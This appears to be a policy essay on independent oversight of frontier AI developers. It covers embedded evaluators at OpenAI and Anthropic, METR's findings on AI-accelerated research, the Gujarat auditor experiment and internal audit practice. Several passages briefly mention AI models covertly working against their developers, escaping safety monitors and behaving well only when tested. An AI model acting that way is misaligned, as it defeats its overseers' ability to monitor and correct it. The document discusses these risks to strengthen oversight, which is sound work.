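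Meta already has a model for a stronger body in its privacy committee. The Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to create this independent board committee in 2019, as part of a $5 billion settlement of a privacy case. A separate nominating committee of independent directors picks the members, and removing one takes a supermajority. The settlement also required Facebook to appoint privacy compliance officers whom only the privacy committee, not Zuckerberg, can remove.

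These protections have not guaranteed good results. In 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, which Meta disputed. And the committee's job is to protect personal data, not to judge whether a model is dangerous. But the order protects both the people who do the checking and the directors they report to, and Zuckerberg cannot withdraw that protection on his own because a regulator imposed it.

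## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

No American law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to show outsiders the models they use only internally, so outsiders must negotiate access with each company. In 2026 both companies let in a few embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. The developer decides whether to invite them, what they see, and how much of their evidence others can read.

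### Why developers let outsiders in

Outside testing used to focus on models about to be released. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability before customers have access to it. They reveal much less about what happens while only the company's staff and its own agents use a model, or about whether training rewards bad behaviour. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

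The companies have good reasons to want outside evaluators, who can find faults that staff have missed and may convince people who distrust a company's own reports. OpenAI badly needed that credibility after the break-in. AI labs and the Trump administration have also promoted independent evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

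The developers' main worry is that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments.

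METR charges AI companies nothing, but it needs their permission to test models that exist only on their servers. It can test a model whose weights are published without the developer's involvement, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that it has done so with several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

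### The three-week pilot at OpenAI

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring. The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises.

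METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The agreement let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and The Straits Times reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. If the summary doesn't mention a subject, readers can't tell whether the researchers never examined it, left it out for brevity or had to remove it.

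Some secrecy was justified, because a detailed account of how to escape a monitor would help attackers, and future models might learn from it. But that is hardly a reason to hide the fact that the company removed something. OpenAI could have offered more generous terms. In the Hugging Face investigation, which METR and Redwood published that August, the investigators could tell readers where a redaction affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

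The pilot was probably worth doing even on these terms, because OpenAI's engineers got the full findings and could act on them. It was less useful to people outside the company, who had to trust the evaluators' summary and OpenAI's account of the repairs.

### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He also argued for embedding outside evaluators in the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable choice, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access".

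OpenAI announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November, the day California sued it. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining models' behaviour, and Goodfire tries to work out what happens inside them. The terms below come from thezvi, who quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length, and from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

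| Assessor | Task | Limits on time or scope | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, subject to redaction |
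| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the insides of models to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

These agreements allow much more work than the summer pilot did. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with six person-weeks for METR and Redwood in the pilot. METR can also choose its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it has been given.

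The evaluators' scope is still narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect decisions to release a model.

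Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of its independence, but the possibility of a better offer still gives Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI.

#### Whom the evaluators can talk to

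Apollo can speak only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

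An approved list helps the people on it. OpenAI's staff have had reason to be wary of evaluators since the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main contact during the Hugging Face investigation. But an engineer on Apollo's list at least knows that talking to Apollo is allowed.

The arrangement could make matters worse for people who aren't on the list. Suppose an engineer among them thinks managers have given Apollo incomplete records. If the engineer contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the engineer and Apollo can discuss the concern properly. The engineer might reasonably keep quiet instead, and the people a company leaves off such a list may include some of those the evaluators most need to hear from.

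#### What happens to what they hear

Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish that information independently or the company provides a formal attestation, a statement it stands behind.

If an approved engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring tool was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in the tool's records, but only if those records fall within the agreed models and dates. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the tool was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

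The rule has some merit, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company that has formally attested to something false is in more trouble than one whose employee misspoke. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true, embarrassing fact out of a report by saying nothing, as long as Apollo can't prove the fact another way.

The redaction terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Similarly, OpenAI can withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could make the company look bad.

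These promises are hard to enforce because the same document can be both confidential and embarrassing. If Apollo and OpenAI disagree about the reason for a redaction, Apollo's recourse is to tell readers that its evidence is incomplete. That could do some damage to OpenAI's credibility, but it doesn't get the evidence published.

#### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI calls the agreements the first phase of a longer programme. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. OpenAI says it developed the procedures with input from the evaluators to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It says evaluators can ask to speak with people not on the approved list, and that the work supports its commitment to independent assessment under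 the White House Accord.

The critics mostly accept that the projects are worthwhile but object that the agreements fall short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said of interviews with employees, "They help you find your blind spots." Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow but said the collaborations were reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

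All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn thought the company was retreating from its pledge. Korbak called the September statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week there, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

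The critics are right that the new access falls short of the pledge. An employee can read Slack, talk to colleagues without permission and stay for longer than four months, and OpenAI itself describes the new access as covering "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. OpenAI's defence is stronger as an argument about what was practical by November. Giving dozens of strangers unrestricted access to a company that is still repairing its security would be risky, and Altman could have said so in September. He could also say now whether OpenAI still intends to grant the access he described, and by when.

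### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's largest project at Anthropic began before either chief executive had made a pledge. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than anyone has prepared for. The companies hold most of the evidence about this.

Anthropic had already let METR criticise its February risk report, the company's published account of its models' dangers and safeguards. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report relied too heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

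METR had also tried a way of publishing confidential findings earlier in the year, when it assessed four developers together, with access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies approve which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report.

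#### What METR saw and what it found

The access in the autumn was much deeper. thezvi quotes METR's description of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power it used for training, records of how efficient its training methods had become, internal surveys, and documents about research AI had done by itself. METR held about 15 interviews with important staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. Two of the company's leading experts on the question met METR's team often. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive to share even with METR.

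METR published two documents on 5 November. In the first, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

Part of the estimate rests on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with only public data could not have included them.

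METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for around 80% of it. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's speed doesn't translate directly into a company's.

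The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

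METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. thezvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That may make the result more credible to the Trump administration officials who distrust evaluators linked to effective altruism.

#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

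METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to tell readers whether a finding depended on them. It used these rights to publish a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss, which appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. Anthropic therefore controlled most of the evidence but not METR's overall conclusions. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions on their own.

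When an evaluator's evidence is not public, readers have to depend on the evaluator's reputation. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the undisclosed evidence could also be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so another competent team might have reached a different estimate from the same files.

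Sam McCandlish, who is again Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

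His second reason is serious, and a safety researcher with no shares in Anthropic could hold it too. But it supports the same redactions as the commercial reason, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

OpenAI soon showed that a company could publish at least some of this kind of data. On 22 November it released a record of how well its successive base models predict text, and METR used it to estimate how much faster the models were improving. METR needed no contract and had nothing to redact. McCandlish could fairly answer that such a record shows a company's rate of progress without revealing its methods.

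The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi endorsed the idea, adding that Congress should want to see the full report. A government body with the expertise to read the report may be able to tell others whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions while keeping the details secret from rivals.

#### The August risk report

METR's second document reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published three months earlier, in August. Anthropic wrote in that report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports.

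Anthropic's sentence could still be true. The company was comparing its research with and without AI, whereas METR's estimate of a doubling compares late 2026 with an earlier period. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully say "not yet twice" and still leave readers thinking that less had changed than really had.

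An evaluator without access to the private data could hardly have established this. But the correction took 12 weeks to appear, and until then investors and lawmakers had only the company's version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, also had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but had not used it when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review happened because Anthropic's management agreed to it.

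### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. It applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. When METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

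The declaration came five days after METR's report and eight days before Anthropic priced its shares. METR's findings may have prompted the declaration, but McCandlish had already promised that the company would do its own analysis of where it stood. Securities lawyers would probably also have wanted the matter settled before the sale.

A policy that responds to forecasts is more cautious than one that waits for a dangerous speed-up to show in a company's data, because a company that waits will act too late. But the wording also allowed Anthropic to accept the label without accepting Cotra's view that the speed-up had already happened. If it had agreed with her, people would have asked when it passed the threshold and why the August report hadn't said so. An expectation doesn't require a date for when the threshold was passed, and outsiders can't check an expectation that rests on unreleased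 models.

METR had no formal part in this decision. It could publish a conclusion that made the threshold harder to ignore, but Anthropic interpreted its own policy and chose the grounds for the decision.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Companies in other industries also choose their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when they no longer can, in a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

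The experiment covered 473 plants. The economists randomly chose 233, changed the rules for them, and left the other 240 under the old system.

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that plants could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors from a common pool. The fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements at the same chimneys and pipes. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
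4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the repeat measurements.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems during the same period, and they too reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the old system led auditors who could do the job properly to file false reports.

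Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the pool or the repeat checks.

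#### What AI evaluators lack

OpenAI selected its four assessors, and Anthropic invited METR. Nobody assigns evaluators to AI companies at random. OpenAI and Anthropic also negotiate the scope of the evaluations, which the plants in Gujarat could not do because the regulator had set out what an audit must measure.

The AI industry has no common pool either, although METR's donors partly fill that role by letting it work without relying on developers' fees. A pool for AI evaluators would have to allocate access. An evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money but does need its invitation is still somewhat like the auditors under Gujarat's old system, who knew that a harsh report could be their last for that client.

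Repeat checks are also missing, and they would be easier to introduce than the rest. Anthropic could give a second team the data that METR saw, have each team make its estimate without knowing the other's, and then compare the two. Neither team would have to publish a trade secret. Readers would then have some evidence of how far they can trust METR's judgement, instead of having to rely on its reputation.

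The comparison is weak in other ways. The Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers, and nothing suggests that METR or Apollo does. METR has published conclusions unfavorable to its hosts. The pressure on AI evaluators mainly limits what they can examine. For example, they don't get to examine how OpenAI handles its internal incidents. A randomly assigned evaluator with the same narrow contract would miss the same things.

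A correct pollution reading is also much easier to define. Two competent engineers who test the same chimney in the same conditions should get similar results, but METR's staff disagreed about what Anthropic's data meant. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, as the auditors in Gujarat did, they might try to guess what that team would think. Random assignment would also work differently with five developers and a handful of qualified evaluators than with hundreds of plants, partly because an evaluator who returns to the same company learns where to look.

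The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could enforce a legal limit on pollution and close plants. Truthful reports reduced pollution because the owners of the dirtiest plants knew the regulator had these powers. No American regulator has set a limit on how fast AI may speed up its own development, so Anthropic was free to continue after METR found that the pace there had doubled.

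## Internal audit: reporting past management to the board

The auditors in Gujarat worked for outside firms. Most large companies also employ their own auditors, who examine how the company manages its risks and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Internal audit became a discipline in the 1930s and is now normal in listed companies, banks and public bodies. As employees, internal auditors can see far more than an outsider, but they also have some protection from the chief executive. Few safety staff at AI developers have both that access and that protection.

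### What separates auditors from managers

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025. Under these standards, internal audit starts with a charter, which the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, writes and the board approves. The charter sets out what the auditors may examine and to whom they report, so a manager who wants to keep them out of a department has to challenge a document the board has already approved.

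The board also authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal, after hearing management's views. It approves the audit budget, but it only has to "provide input" on the chief auditor's performance review and salary, so the chief executive may still be able to decide the chief auditor's bonus.

Chief auditors often answer to the board for their findings, usually through its audit committee, and to a senior executive for everyday administration. The IIA prefers that executive to be the chief executive, because a chief auditor who works for the finance director would find it hard to audit the finance department impartially. The chief auditor and the board should meet without managers present at least once a year, and ideally every quarter.

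Internal auditors should not audit their own work. If a chief auditor takes temporary charge of compliance, for example, an independent third party has to check that department during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. Auditors should also have unrestricted access to the data, records, staff and property they need, and the chief auditor has to tell the board about any interference.

Internal auditors have no power to block management's decisions. If managers accept a risk that seems greater than the company has said it will tolerate, the chief auditor raises it with those managers, then with senior executives, and finally with the board. Under the standards, it is "not the responsibility of the chief audit executive to resolve the risk".

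These standards bind auditors as professionals, but they can't compel a board to do its part. The IIA's *Ethics and Pressure* (2016) gives some idea of how practice differed under earlier versions. In a global survey, 72% of chief auditors reported mainly to an audit committee or board, but management still made the final choice of chief auditor at 35% of organisations. In North America, management was responsible for 61% of chief auditors' performance reviews.

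### The three lines

The IIA uses its Three Lines Model to explain how internal auditors differ from others who deal with risk. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line gives expert help, monitors the first line and challenges it. Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of the other two. A new version from July 2026, described in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, is aimed mainly at boards but keeps the three lines.

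| Place in the model | Who belongs there at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| First line | Researchers who train a model, engineers who release it, and evaluators who work within those teams |
| Second line | A separate evaluation team, or an internal safety committee such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Third line | Internal auditors |
| Governing body, above the lines | The board and its committees, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

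An evaluation team that reports directly to the board can still belong to the second line. The IIA considers people in second-line roles "never fully independent from management", because their tests and advice form part of management's decisions. A safety committee that has recommended a release has a reason to defend it later, which the auditors lack because they took no part in the decision.

Suppose an evaluation team finds that a new model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and the safety committee recommends releasing it with an extra filter. An internal auditor would check that the team ran every test the company's policy requires, that every bad result reached the committee, and that the engineers switched on the filter, without necessarily repeating the tests. Developers employ many people to judge models, but they seem to have few whose main job is to check how those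 people work.

### Schuett's argument

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed that AI companies adopt established internal audit practice instead of inventing their own. He points out that most directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief auditor can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how dangerous a model is.

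Schuett expects auditors to be useful partly because a company's model evaluations can mislead it. Staff may never test for a particular ability, so auditors could examine how they choose their tests and compare those choices with other developers'. Laboratory results may not predict what a model does in the real world, which auditors could investigate by trying to predict later results from earlier ones. The people who build a model often test it too, and may unintentionally play down a worrying result, so auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge them. A model might also behave well only because it is being tested, but auditors would need considerable technical skill to investigate this.

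Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A pause would cost the company a great deal, so its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. An auditor could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff had treated the framework as more than a formality. None of OpenAI's outside assessors has this task.

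Schuett's second benefit is a better-informed board. He mentions OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, though he doubts that anyone can tell what internal audit would have changed. An audit might at least have given the directors documented examples to show the staff. Internal audit could have been more useful before the Hugging Face break-in, when the people who saw early warnings seem not to have passed them on. Checking how on-call staff pass on alerts is ordinary work for internal auditors, and could have found the weakness before July.

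The remaining benefit he describes is for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a research lead is hiding a danger could tell the auditors, who don't work for that lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors are inside the company, the engineer wouldn't have to reveal secrets to an outsider. SB 53 now adds a legal advantage, since its protection for safety staff would probably cover a warning of serious danger given to an internal auditor.

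Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, and that researchers may find it bureaucratic or fear that it will expose their mistakes. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit that found flaws in the methods could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might have been good for both society and the company.

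Capture is a more serious problem. Executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so Schuett wants outside assessors as well. The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to find faults, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. He doesn't think these limits outweigh the benefits, but he wouldn't rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

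### How a developer could build one

Schuett left open what these auditors would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) addresses that question, and most of its answers involve a trade-off between better evidence and some drawback.

They distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. A model audit might check whether a test for dangerous abilities measures them. It gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and soon out of date, because people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. A system audit covers areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit examines who makes decisions and with what information. It is the cheapest kind and stays valid longest, but it can miss what is happening in practice. In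 2017, for example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers used it.

A company also has to decide whether to use its own staff or an outside firm for internal audit. Its own staff know its systems and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their verdicts. If they come from the safety team, they may have to audit controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may want to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixture the most flexible option, with a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists. A company can change its approach as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by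 2024.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI developers than for most companies because a stolen model could do great damage. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four kinds.

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, and auditors can't plan their work without it.
- Procedural information describes how controls are meant to work. It could help an attacker get round them.
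- Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and watching people work. Without it, auditors can judge the design of a control but not whether staff follow it.
- Technical information includes logs, test results and the model's weights. It is the most dangerous to leak, but auditors need at least some of it to check a model or its security.

They suggest letting auditors view the most sensitive material in monitored sessions, for a limited time, or in a secure room that nothing may leave. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The board would then at least know that managers had withheld something.

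Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major release every 110 days for a frontier developer, which could mean three new models between audits. More frequent audits would take time from the safety staff who have to test those models. As a compromise, the paper proposes keeping yearly audits for governance and adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software could check some controls continuously, but it would also need to be audited.

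### What developers have, and what Europe asks for

In the 2024 revision of his paper, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer. A year later, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Since then, no developer appears to have announced internal auditors who cover model safety. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are listed companies and may well have internal auditors for their accounts and ordinary business controls, which is different work from auditing model safety.

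Anthropic has something similar in its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. The team is valuable because it is allowed to embarrass its colleagues. But it seems to work within the research organisation, which would make it part of the second line. The internal teams that companies must form under the White House Accord by the end of December could come closer to internal audit, since a board committee is to receive their reports. Whether they qualify will depend largely on who appoints and pays their leaders.

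The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its Commitment 8 requires companies that sign to assign responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. They must assign people to oversee the risk, manage it, support and monitor those who manage it, and assure the board or a similar independent body that the whole process is adequate. These roles closely follow the three lines. The code suggests that a chief audit executive or head of internal audit could provide the assurance.

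OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Gomez and colleagues point out that signatories can choose how to organise the assurance and whether to use their own staff or outsiders. A company can therefore comply without hiring a chief auditor whom only the board can remove. The assurance also goes to the company's governing body, so people outside the company may never learn what it contained.

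### Evidence on the reporting line

Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a consultant, studied how much pressure internal auditors face for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). They interviewed heads of audit, ran a focus group and surveyed 494 chief auditors in North America, according to the Journal of Accountancy. About 55% of those surveyed had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% had been told not to examine a high-risk area. Accounting Today reported in *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* that 32% had been sent to audit low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or punish someone.

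Access to the board didn't necessarily protect chief auditors. In a presentation of the results, Miller described one who defied an executive by taking a problem to the board. The executives then left the auditor out of important meetings. In another case, an executive gave the board their own version of events before the auditor could speak. One chief executive, on a lawyer's advice, avoided direct knowledge of a problem by refusing to meet the chief auditor.

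The survey doesn't show how many auditors obeyed, and it counts one incident in a long career the same as constant interference. Some of the pressure may have been honest disagreement about the facts. Rittenberg's later analysis for the IIA, based on a worldwide survey, produced lower figures. Of about 10,000 internal auditors who answered the question, 23% said they had been directed to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief auditors, 29% said they had.

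In the worldwide survey, 38% of the chief auditors who had felt the pressure named the chief executive as a source, 12% the board and 6% the audit committee. They could name more than one. Pressure from the board is harder to resist than pressure from the chief executive because the auditor has nobody higher in the company to turn to.

Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose compared auditors who report to the board with otherwise similar auditors who report to management, which neither survey did. In their experiments, described in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (2010), 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical case. The researchers varied how high the risk was and whether the auditor would report to management or to the audit committee.

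The researchers found that auditors who were to report to the committee gave lower assessments of fraud risk than those who were to report to management. They also saw more personal danger in telling the committee that the risk was high. If the reporting line works as intended, it should have the opposite effect and make auditors more willing to report a high risk to the committee.

Their caution makes sense if they expected to go on working with the managers. An auditor can warn a manager privately and give them a chance to fix the problem, but reporting to the committee means accusing the manager in front of the directors. If the manager still influences the auditor's pay and next job, the direct line to the board makes reporting bad news riskier without protecting the auditor.

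The experiment used invented cases and measured a judgement about risk rather than a decision to hide a documented fault. An auditor with proof that a safeguard was switched off might behave differently. But much of what a safety auditor would report is also a matter of judgement, and an auditor could easily call a danger "moderate" instead of "high" without lying. The result is a good reason for an AI developer's board to set the chief auditor's pay itself, though the profession's standards don't require this.

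### Tirole's owner, supervisor and worker

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole explained why keeping a supervisor honest can be expensive. In his model, an owner employs a worker who knows something the owner doesn't and a supervisor who may discover it. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The supervisor can also make a secret deal with the worker.

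A simplified example shows how this works.

1. The owner wants a job done that is worth 200. It is equally likely to be hard or easy. The worker will do a hard job for 100 and an easy one for 60, but only the worker knows which it is. The owner pays 100 every time, because an offer of 60 would leave the hard jobs undone. Whenever the job is easy, the worker gains an extra 40.
2. The owner hires a supervisor, who finds proof in half of the easy jobs, or a quarter of all jobs. With proof, the owner can pay 60 instead of 100. An honest supervisor would therefore save the owner an average of 10 per job, before the supervisor's salary.
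3. The worker would give up to 40 to keep the proof hidden. If the supervisor earns a fixed salary, both of them gain from a bribe of 20, and the owner learns nothing.
4. To prevent this, the owner promises the supervisor 40 for each proof. The worker can't profitably offer more. But the owner now spends on rewards everything that the proof saves.
5. The owner can recover some of the money by lowering the supervisor's salary. The rewards are worth an average of 10 per job, but they are uncertain and Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk. If the supervisor accepts a salary cut of only 6, the owner gains 6 per job from supervision instead of 10. The missing 4 is the cost of preventing the secret deal.

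Inside a company, the board or the shareholders are the owner, the internal auditor is the supervisor, and management is the worker. The bribe may be a good performance review, a larger team or the prospect of a senior job, but is rarely cash. Threatening to withhold these things has much the same effect.

The owner can spend less on rewards if managers have less to offer the auditor. Suppose a favour that costs a manager 40 is worth only 25 to the auditor, perhaps because the auditor doesn't trust the manager to deliver it. The owner can then match it with a reward of 25. The profession's standards work mainly this way, by taking control of the auditor's job and budget away from management.

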